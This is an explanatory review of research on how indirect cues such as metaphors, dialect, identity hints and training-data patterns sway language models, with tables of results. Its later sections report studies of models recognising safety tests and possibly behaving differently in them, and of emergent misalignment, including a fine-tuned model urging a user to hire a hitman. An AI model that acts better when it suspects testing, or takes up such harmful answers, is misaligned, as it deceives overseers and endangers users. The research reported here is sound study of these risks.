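The 4.4-point difference in the second row agrees with the original finding, but its margin of error is about 6 points either way. The reply reports a significant effect from a statistical model that also accounts for characteristics such as age and politics. That result is less convincing because a search procedure selected which characteristics to include.

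Thibodeau and Boroditsky then offered 521 new people only two policies, street patrols and education reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky call this significant because 54.4% of all choices matched the metaphor, more than the 50% expected by chance. Compared directly, however, the two groups differ by 7.6 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points on the same question, whereas in 2011 the metaphor had made more difference than party did.

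The metaphor probably affects people, but by much less than the 18 points found in the original 2011 experiment. A language model that shifted by 18 points would match that result but would be more susceptible to the metaphor than people seem to be in later experiments.

### Do such metaphors sway language models?

*Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (Flusberg and Holmes, 2024) adapted a range of framing experiments for language models, including some with figurative language. The models showed some of the effects found in people but not others. The published abstract doesn't establish whether metaphor effects were among those the models showed, and it includes no model names or effect sizes.

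*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) includes a figure in which the beast metaphor leads a model toward jails and the virus metaphor leads it toward schools and jobs. The figure illustrates the paper's idea but isn't a controlled test, which would need repeated runs and a neutral version. The paper's experiments are about metaphors in training data, not in prompts.

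No published experiment seems to properly compare how much a metaphor like crime as a beast sways models of different sizes. The closest is Smilga's set of prompts with names and idioms, on which the smallest of four models leaked more than the largest. But leakage from an idiom usually means that its literal sense affects the answer, as when "cold feet" led GPT-4o to mention an injured ankle. That is a failure to ignore the literal sense, whereas the beast metaphor works by applying ideas about animals to crime.

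One could run such an experiment by giving the Addison report to several models from one family, with "beast", "virus" or "problem" in the first sentence. A second set of prompts would put the same words in an unrelated sentence, like the synonym task. Suppose these were the differences in support for enforcement between "beast" and "virus":

| Model | Word describes crime | Word is in an unrelated sentence | Difference |
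|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Large | 14 points | 3 points | 11 points |

In this invented example, the larger model is better at ignoring an irrelevant word but more influenced by the mapping. An experiment without the unrelated sentence would show only a rise from 10 to 14 points. The subtraction is rough, because a word may also have a stronger association with crime when the two appear in the same sentence.

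The experiment should also attribute the metaphor to someone other than the user, such as a newspaper. A user who calls crime a beast may want tough measures, and a model that infers this is responding to evidence about the user.

### Do larger models understand metaphors better?

Comșa and colleagues' test, MiQA, checks whether models can tell when a phrase is figurative. The first type of question asks what a sentence could imply. For "I see what you mean", the choices are "My eyes are working well" and "I understand you". The second type asks which sentence implies a given statement, such as "My eyes are working well". The researchers wrote 150 questions of each type. The table shows accuracy without examples and with five solved examples. Guessing would score 50%. The GPT-3 model sizes are estimates from outside sources.

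| Model | Parameters | Forward, no examples | Forward, five | Backward, no examples | Backward, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 54.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 53.7% | 66.3% | 53.0% | 65.3% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 89.7% | 96.3% | 71.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion | 52.3% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
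| GPT-3 DaVinci | 175 billion | 89.3% | 98.7% | 77.3% | 95.7% |

People scored 99.6% on the forward questions and 96.4% on the backward ones. Scores rose sharply between the middle and largest models, but a much smaller model also did well. A version of DeBERTa, a type of model that analyzes text instead of generating it, scored 78.0% and 74.0% with 44 million parameters. Its developers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model is about 1,400 times larger and did far worse without examples, though the comparison isn't exact because the scoring method was different. Some of what the small general models lacked may have been the ability to handle this kind of question rather than knowledge of metaphors.

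A later test found smaller differences between sizes. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, gave seven models pairs of sentences from five datasets and asked whether the first implied the second. To answer, a model might have to know that someone who "devours" a book reads it eagerly. The researchers also had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The table shows accuracy with a prompt that explains the steps of the task, averaged equally over the five datasets. (The paper's own averages leave out one dataset for Qwen and Gemma.)

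| Model | Metaphorical version | Literal version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 90.7% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 88.4% | 85.3% |

The larger model did better in every family, by 5 to 8 points on metaphors and 3 to 7 on literal sentences, so much of the gain seems to come from better inference in general. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap between two sentences and their length affect the scores more than the presence of a metaphor does. The literal scores may be a little too low, though, because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning while the answer key stays the same.

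### Why understanding a metaphor isn't the same as following it

To score well on MiQA, a model has to reject literal inferences from metaphors, such as the inference that a hammer could break a plan that "is not solid". A model that can do this should be less likely to bring literal feet into its output when a prompt contains "cold feet", so better comprehension should weaken the literal kind of influence.

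It could strengthen the other kind, since a model must understand how crime resembles a beast before it can infer from hunting and caging a beast that criminals should be caught and jailed. But understanding a metaphor also includes knowing where the resemblance ends. A good reader may take "crime is a beast" to mean that crime is severe and frightening, and then choose policies on other grounds. People score almost perfectly on MiQA, yet the beast metaphor shifted their choices by 18 points in one experiment and by little or nothing in others. Comprehension scores alone therefore can't predict how much a metaphor will influence a model.

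### Asking a model to find its own analogies

Mappings can also be useful on purpose. *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes prompts that use metaphors to help models reason about abstract problems. A better-known method is analogical prompting, which Yasunaga and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023). A single prompt has the model do three things:

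1. Recall a few problems that are relevant to the new one but different from each other.
2. Solve each of them.
3. Solve the new problem.

Suppose a model is asked how long two pipes take to fill a tank together if one takes 3 hours alone and the other takes 6. The model might recall a problem about two painters who would take 4 and 12 hours to paint a house alone. Together they paint 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of the house per hour, so they take 3 hours. The pipes correspond to the painters and the tank to the house, so the pipes fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank per hour and take 2 hours.

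Yasunaga and colleagues report an average gain of about 4 percentage points over other ways of prompting for step-by-step reasoning, on tasks that included math and programming. They also compared several older OpenAI models. The stronger ones did better with examples they had produced themselves, while the weaker ones did better with solved examples from a dataset. This may be because weaker models recall poor examples or solve them wrongly. But the models differed in training as well as size, so size alone may not explain the result.

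The gain doesn't prove that the models used the analogy. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin and colleagues (2024) had models produce random problems instead of relevant ones, and the random problems often helped as much. On a set of grade-school math questions, random biology problems raised performance by about 4%. Performance depended most on whether the model solved its own examples correctly. A biology problem can't help with arithmetic through an analogy like the one between pipes and painters. Writing out any correct solution may simply encourage careful work on the next problem.

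Analogical prompting directly instructs a model to recall related problems, but an indirect cue can also lead it to do so. In Gema and colleagues' question about rooms, the cue was the question's resemblance to the birthday puzzle. A model that readily recalls seemingly related problems needs to check that the similarity is real.

### Altered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of the analogy problems they tried, and took this as evidence of a general ability to find abstract patterns. Some of the problems used letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", the natural answer for "i j k l" is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place.

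In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) questioned whether models solve letter-string analogies by general reasoning. The ordinary alphabet is common in internet text, so a model might rely on familiarity with it. They gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem with the alphabet reordered. If the order is "t m a q j w e", for instance, and "t m a" becomes "t m q", then "q j w" should become "q j e", because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the order. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply.

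Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

Suppose a model finds the right rule 90% of the time but finds the next letter in a strange alphabet only 60% of the time. If these errors are independent, it will get 54% of the altered problems right, and code that removes the errors in finding the next letter will raise that to 90%. A low score on the altered problems is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the abstract rule. The result with code is better evidence that GPT-4 had the rule. But people didn't need code, and an ability that breaks down when the symbols change is less general than theirs.

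These experiments tested models only up to GPT-4, which is far behind the strongest models of 2026, so they can't show whether current models have the same weakness. Repeating them on newer models would be more informative if each model had to state the rule before applying it, because that would separate errors in finding the pattern from errors in counting.

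## Hints about people and about being tested

Some inputs suggest a fact about a person without stating it. The name Julia suggests a woman, a dialect can suggest a speaker's race, and praying five times a day suggests a religion. Some hints are less reliable than others. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImplicitBBQ* that Jean is a woman's name in English but a man's in French.

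Developers train models to avoid stereotypes about groups that a prompt names. If that training covers fewer inputs than a model understands, a hint about a group can still bring out the stereotype. A larger model that recognizes more hints might then stereotype more.

### The same message in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and asked what the writers were like. The prompts never mentioned race. One writer says of bad dreams that "they be feelin too real", and the version in standardized American English is "they feel too real". The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes 2,019 such pairs, along with tweets in the two dialects whose meanings didn't match.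 The pairs are the stricter test because only the dialect differs.

To measure covert stereotypes, the researchers gave models text in each dialect, had them complete the sentence "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy". To measure overt stereotypes, they asked about African Americans directly. GPT-4's strongest overt associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", while its strongest covert associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

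The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standardized English 62.1% of the time. Dialect is not evidence of guilt, so this difference is unjustified. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with added errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the stereotypes.

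Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and had weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones. We would expect this if models respond more strongly to hints they recognize better, while training restrains only their response to named groups. However, the researchers grouped models from different families by size, so differences in training may explain part of the trend. The newest model they tested, GPT-4, dates from 2023.

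A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 also suggests that training on human feedback affected only the overt stereotypes. OpenAI used this training for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-3. The average strength of overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, on a scale where 0 means no association. The average for covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper says feedback widened the gap between the two, which happened mainly because the overt stereotypes weakened.

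### Two ways to score implicit bias

Two papers from January 2025 report a similar split in newer models. Both call a stereotype explicit if a model expresses it when asked about a group, and implicit if it appears only indirectly.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence with two blanks as its implicit test, such as "___ is good as ___ is bad". The model fills the blanks from a list of ten names or other words, five for each of two groups. The implicit score is the share of trials in which both choices fit the stereotype. In the explicit test, the model reads the stereotyped sentence with the groups named and rates its agreement. The explicit score is the share of trials in which it agrees or strongly agrees.

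The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.03 on the explicit test and about 0.72 on the implicit one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that as models get larger and train on more data, explicit bias falls and implicit bias rises.

These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a fair model wouldn't score 0 on the implicit test. Random choices would match the stereotype in 1/2 × 5/9 of trials, or about 0.28. A model that understood the sentence calls for a contrast would always choose one word from each group, and would score 0.50 even if it assigned the groups at random. So part of the rise with size could come from larger models understanding the task better. But the largest model scored 0.72, well above 0.50, so it did lean toward the stereotypes.

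The table averages the results for six assistants over six kinds of stereotype. The strongest model in a public chat ranking comes first.

| Assistant | Implicit score | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Among these assistants, the three strongest also had the highest explicit scores, so the two kinds of bias didn't move in opposite directions. The averages also hide large differences between stereotypes. Scores for linking jobs to men or women ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, but no assistant scored above 0.46 on race. The researchers chose jobs with very different shares of men and women in the United States, and the test doesn't let a model decline to choose. A model with no other information may just be using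 those statistics.

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, measured implicit bias through simulated decisions. A model first invents a character from a given group, then plays that character and decides, for example, whether to evacuate before a possible flood. The score is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate. If 90% of the women, 85% of the nonbinary characters and 60% of the men evacuate, the score is 0.30. To measure explicit bias, they tell the model that somebody evacuated, have it guess the person's group, with "unknown" as an option, and apply the same formula to the guesses. The table shows averages over 12 combinations of group and decision.

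| Model | Explicit score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.55 |

Implicit bias rose sharply between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and then stayed about the same, while most of the fall in explicit bias came a generation later. GPT-3 scored low on implicit bias because most of its characters made the same choice whatever their group or situation, not because it was fair. The generations also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

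It is also a poor test of indirect cues, because the researchers named the group when they asked for each character and had the model describe how likely the character would be to evacuate. A model that then has the character evacuate is following that description. When the researchers left out the descriptions and gave GPT-4o only a name and a group, the gender and race differences in evacuation were no longer significant. The stereotypes seem to enter mostly when the model writes the character. They can be extreme, with 99 of 100 Asian characters following official advice to stay away from a protest and none of the Black or Native American characters doing so.

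A broader survey, *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2024), ran a word-association test and a decision test on more than 50 models and found no steady trend with model size. The average score rose from 40% to 76% to 81% across the three sizes of Llama 2. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 64% at 8 billion parameters to 91% at 70 billion, then fell to 76% at 405 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 36% at 9 billion parameters to 6% at 27 billion. The larger Gemma model scored exactly 0 on the decision test, but it may have declined to choose rather than chosen fairly.

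### When the right answer is "unknown"

ImplicitBBQ, the test by Vedula and colleagues, does allow a model to decline to answer. It adapts questions from the stereotype test BBQ by replacing the names of groups with descriptions of habits or traits. For example, "Person A prays namaz" suggests a Muslim without using the word. The researchers kept only hints that people reliably linked to the intended group, and dropped questions that the hint itself could help answer.

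The table shows accuracy on questions where the text doesn't settle the answer, so the correct response is "unknown" and any other response is a guess. The last column estimates the share of guesses that fit the stereotype, where 50% would mean no lean either way. The estimates are rough because they come from the paper's bias scores, which combine how often a model guesses with which way its guesses lean.

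| Model | Accuracy, group named | Accuracy, group hinted at | Guesses that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 83% | 22% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 39% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 19% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 16% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98% | 39% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 29% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 69% | 66% |
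| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 42% | 50% |

Every model did much worse with hints. The prompt's format doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the hints with facts such as "Person A has a blue pen", the eight open models were right at least 93% of the time. They could evidently tell that a pen was irrelevant, but they didn't treat hints about religion or age as irrelevant.

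Size made little difference to how often the open models guessed. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model was right 19% of the time, and its 8-billion-parameter model 16%. But when they guessed, the four larger open models followed the stereotype more often than the four smaller ones (74% to 75%, compared with 67% to 71%). This fits the view that larger models have learned the associations better, though the difference is small and the models come from several families.

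The three closed models guessed less often than the open ones and leaned less toward stereotypes. GPT-5-mini still guessed 58% of the time, but its guesses followed stereotypes about as often as they contradicted them, so overconfidence seems to be a bigger problem for it than stereotyping. All three are small versions of their developers' models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

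### Is it the model, the task or the answer?

The influence of hints depended most on whether the text settled the answer. When it did, the open models chose the right person 91% to 98% of the time despite the hints, and the closed models at least 98% of the time. Hints rarely led a model to the wrong person, but these figures exclude "unknown" responses, so they don't measure how often a model failed to answer. Similarly, irrelevant concepts influenced answers to questions about known facts much less than answers to open-ended questions.

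The results also depend on the task. The fill-in-the-blank test forces a choice, so even a model that would otherwise answer "unknown" has to link the groups to the attributes. The high implicit scores on that test and the low accuracy on ImplicitBBQ therefore reflect different failures. Allowing "unknown" as an answer doesn't solve the problem by itself, but models can learn to use it. With safety instructions and five solved examples, the open models' average accuracy on hinted questions rose from 27% to 91%, compared with 56% when they were asked to reason step by step. The examples may have taught the models that a hint isn't enough to answer the question, or just to answer "unknown" more often.

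Models also differ on identical questions, as the 38-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini shows. Training is a likely reason, because some models react strongly to the name of a group. When a text named people's regions and clearly supported the stereotypical answer, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B often chose the answer that went against the stereotype. They didn't do this when the text only hinted at the region. These models seem to have learned to avoid stereotypes partly by reacting to particular words, which would explain why that training carries over so poorly to hints.

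### Do larger models recognize tests better?

A prompt can also contain hints that it is a test rather than a request from an ordinary user. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. It worries them because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better in them than in ordinary use.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness with a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity. They record the activity on examples of tests and of ordinary use, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then score each new prompt by how far its activity lies along that direction. The probe's accuracy is the chance that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

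Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the probe's distance from 0.5 at each model's best layer grows with model size as a power law, which can be used to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

The evidence for such a law is thin. The researchers left Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual patterns and earlier reports that Qwen's training data contained test questions. They acknowledge in an appendix that Qwen models didn't follow the trend. They refer to 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family, so the total apparently includes some of the excluded ones. Choosing the best layer also slightly favors large models, because they have more layers and so more chances to score high by luck.

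Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same method on 11 models, this time including Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of 400 prompts came from a test or real use.

| Family | Parameters | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
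| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 52% |

Neither measure rises steadily with size, and in Gemma 2 both fall. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Qwen didn't fit the power law in either paper and their Gemma models came from different generations. But a power law that holds only when one major model family is left out is a poor basis for forecasts.

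A probe shows that information is present in the network, not that the model uses it. The smallest Llama model had the highest probe score but did barely better than chance when asked, though only 60% of its answers were usable. The information may also not be very abstract. In the two largest Qwen models, the probe worked best on the activity entering one of the first layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and earlier. But the network has hardly begun to combine words at that depth, so the probe could be detecting vocabulary common in tests.

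Newer models are clearly better than guessing at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records as tests or real use. The scores, on the same scale as the probes', ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Newer models aren't always larger, so this is evidence about general progress rather than size.

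The researchers also found that such scores depend on which records and questions the test uses. All the judges rated records from a Claude model as more like real use than records from other models, so a test that mixes records from several models partly measures writing style. Questions that bring out the ability in one model can leave another scoring near chance. The researchers therefore chose questions separately for each model and partly corrected for the source of the records.

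### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

Recognition changes a model's behavior only if the model acts differently when it takes a prompt to be a test. A simple formula separates the two:

change in behavior = (share of tests recognized − share of ordinary prompts mistaken for tests) × effect of taking a prompt to be a test

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 80% of the time when it takes them to be tests and 70% of the time otherwise, an effect of 10 points. If it recognizes 60% of tests and mistakes 20% of ordinary prompts for tests, it will refuse 4 points more often in tests than in ordinary use. If it recognizes 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of ordinary prompts for tests, the difference grows to 9 points. Probes and classification tests measure only how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary prompts, not the 10-point effect.

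A model's responses are a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Probes separated tests from ordinary use in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model had noticed. The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention a test. Pushing the network's activity toward the test side made some models mention tests more often, so the direction can affect what a model writes. The experiment didn't measure whether the models also became more honest or cautious.

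Evidence is mixed on whether hints about being tested change a model's behavior. A note announcing a safety evaluation increased refusals in the multilingual experiment described earlier, but such a note is much more direct than most hints. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said that someone was testing them. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

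According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's documents from 2025 and 2026 describe experiments in which strengthening or removing a model's internal directions linked to test awareness changed its safety-relevant behavior. Such experiments are more informative than comparing responses that mention a test with responses that don't, because those responses may differ in other ways. But a direction that separates tests from ordinary use may also carry other information, such as how formal or artificial a prompt seems, and this could explain the change in behavior.

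These results can be reconciled if models often recognize a test without saying so, because comparing what models say would then miss much of the effect. Some evaluators already take this possibility seriously. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. The evaluator was judging how far to trust the test and did not measure whether the model's behavior changed.

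Training can change how often a model of fixed size mentions tests. *EvalDetectBench* reports that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues followed two Olmo models through training. In the smaller one, the share of responses with any sign of awareness of being tested rose from 0.5% in the base version to 3.7% after the first stage of post-training, then stayed near 3%. The probe already worked on the base versions of both models, so post-training seems to have strengthened a distinction they had learned from ordinary text.

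## Indirect cues in training data

A cue in training data changes the model's parameters, so unlike a cue in a prompt, it can affect answers to later prompts that don't contain it. For example, an assistant that learned from thousands of conversations to say it loves yellow might start recommending a career in school bus driving to users who never mentioned a color.

To measure such an effect, researchers have to train two models, one on data with the cue and one on matched data without it, and compare their answers to the same prompts. Comparing the trained model with the original isn't enough, because any extra training can change a model's answers.

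### Using facts that aren't in the prompt

In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws conclusions from information that was in its training data but isn't in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, and then prompted them to respond as those chatbots. The models failed after ordinary training but often succeeded when the training data included paraphrases of each description. With paraphrases, larger versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA did better than smaller ones. When two sources described the chatbots, the models learned to favor the more reliable one.

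Larger models may also learn from training text in a more abstract way. *Tell, don't show* (2023) describes research by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training examples had most influenced the predictions of models with up to 52 billion parameters. These examples tended to match the prompt in meaning in larger models, but were more likely just to share strings of text with it in smaller ones.

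In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how such training changes Gemma 3 12B internally. In one task, the model learned to choose the safer of two options in invented scenarios, without labels marking which option was safe. When the researchers trained only one layer, the training shifted the network's activity in almost the same way whatever the text, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words closest to this shift included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

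Wang and colleagues suggest that training often pushes a model's activity toward a general concept the model already has. This would explain how a cue in training can affect unrelated prompts and would make abstraction a precondition for the effect. But they studied one model and a light form of training. In some of their other tasks, the push applied only to a code name, such as one that stood for a city.

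### One mechanism for true and false inferences

In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the same mechanism produces useful generalization and false inference. Suppose a model learns in training that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may then infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may infer that Raul codes in Java.

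The researchers tested this with invented names. Each name came with a first fact, such as a city, but only a fifth also came with the second fact. For the remaining names, the table shows where the expected second fact ranked among the possible answers. A rank of 0 means the model gave it the highest probability.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
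|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models made the sensible inference almost perfectly, and most also learned the arbitrary ones to some extent. Some of the weaker results may be little better than guessing. Each test used five pairs of facts, so a model that narrowed the answer to a color but picked among the five at random would have an average rank of about 2. Calling the Java inference false is a little harsh, because everyone in Paris whose programming language appeared in the data used Java. Only knowledge of the wider world shows that this is probably a coincidence.

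To explain the mechanism, the researchers analyzed a network with a single attention layer. A matrix in this network records how much each name adds to the score of each possible answer. The network can learn that matrix directly, or it can learn two matrices whose product gives the same scores, as standard language models do. Both versions can represent exactly the same answers, but training leads them to different ones. Here is a simplified example, in which *x* is the unknown link between Raul and French:

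| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | *x* |

Training tends to find the smallest matrix that fits the data, but the two versions have different measures of size. If the network learns the matrix directly, the measure is based on the sum of the squared entries, 3 + *x*². This is smallest when *x* is 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul's language. If the network learns two matrices, the measure is the nuclear norm, which tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for all the entries. For *x* between 0 and 1, it equals

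√(4 + (1 − *x*)²)

This falls from about 2.24 when *x* is 0 to 2 when *x* is 1, so the network infers that Raul speaks French. The calculation would be the same with "Java" in place of "French", because it has no term for whether one fact causes the other.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The two-matrix network gives the expected answer a lead over every other answer, and the size of that lead depends on how many names had both facts in training. If one name in five did, the lead is at least half the minimum lead on the training data. The one-matrix network gives the expected answer no lead over other answers of the same type.

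The theorem explains how a few coincidences in training data can produce a general false belief. It doesn't predict that larger models will be more prone to this, since the guaranteed lead doesn't depend on the network's size. The proof also assumes that the network always gives the name and the relation equal attention. A full language model may have other ways to learn that cities and programming languages are unrelated.

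### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on harmful examples in one narrow area. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it recommended hiring a hitman.

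Flawed code may indicate what kind of assistant would write it, even though it contains no instructions about how to treat people. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, training on the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, and not just on the code.

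The effect also depends on the form of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions. They also measured how close each test prompt was to the training data inside the original model. After training, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training.

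Li and colleagues reject other researchers' suggestion that the models switch to an evil persona. A malicious model should be malicious in any format. However, they compared averages for groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer where the correlation was strongest, so the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single response. Format also can't explain why the same insecure code is harmless in training when the user asks for it. Both the meaning of the training examples and their similarity to the later prompt seem to matter.

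Training, like prompting, has its own kind of noise, because some training data can pass on misalignment without any visible meaning. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that they had told to be evil, and GPT-4o became misaligned too, especially when the questions resembled the training data in format. Those sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in 2026, reports a similar result after researchers removed such numbers.

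### Do favorite sports teams change political answers?

A favorite sports team is a weaker and more innocent cue than insecure code. In the United States, people associate the South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether a model trained to prefer a region's teams would also adopt the politics associated with that region. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples to name Southern teams as its favorites, and another on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. Both models then rated their support for nine political ideas or institutions from 0 to 9.

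The answers changed, but not in the predicted directions. The original model gave gay marriage a 9 with near certainty, while both trained models occasionally gave it a 1. The original rated its support for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both trained models often rated theirs at 0. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion rights, usually a liberal one. On most questions, the two trained models' answers were closer to each other than to the original's.

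The difference between the two trained models, which is the best measure of the cue's effect, was small. Both models were trained on confident answers to a question about preferences, and Terry suggests that this may have taught them to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any. The training may also have damaged them. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, one response was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

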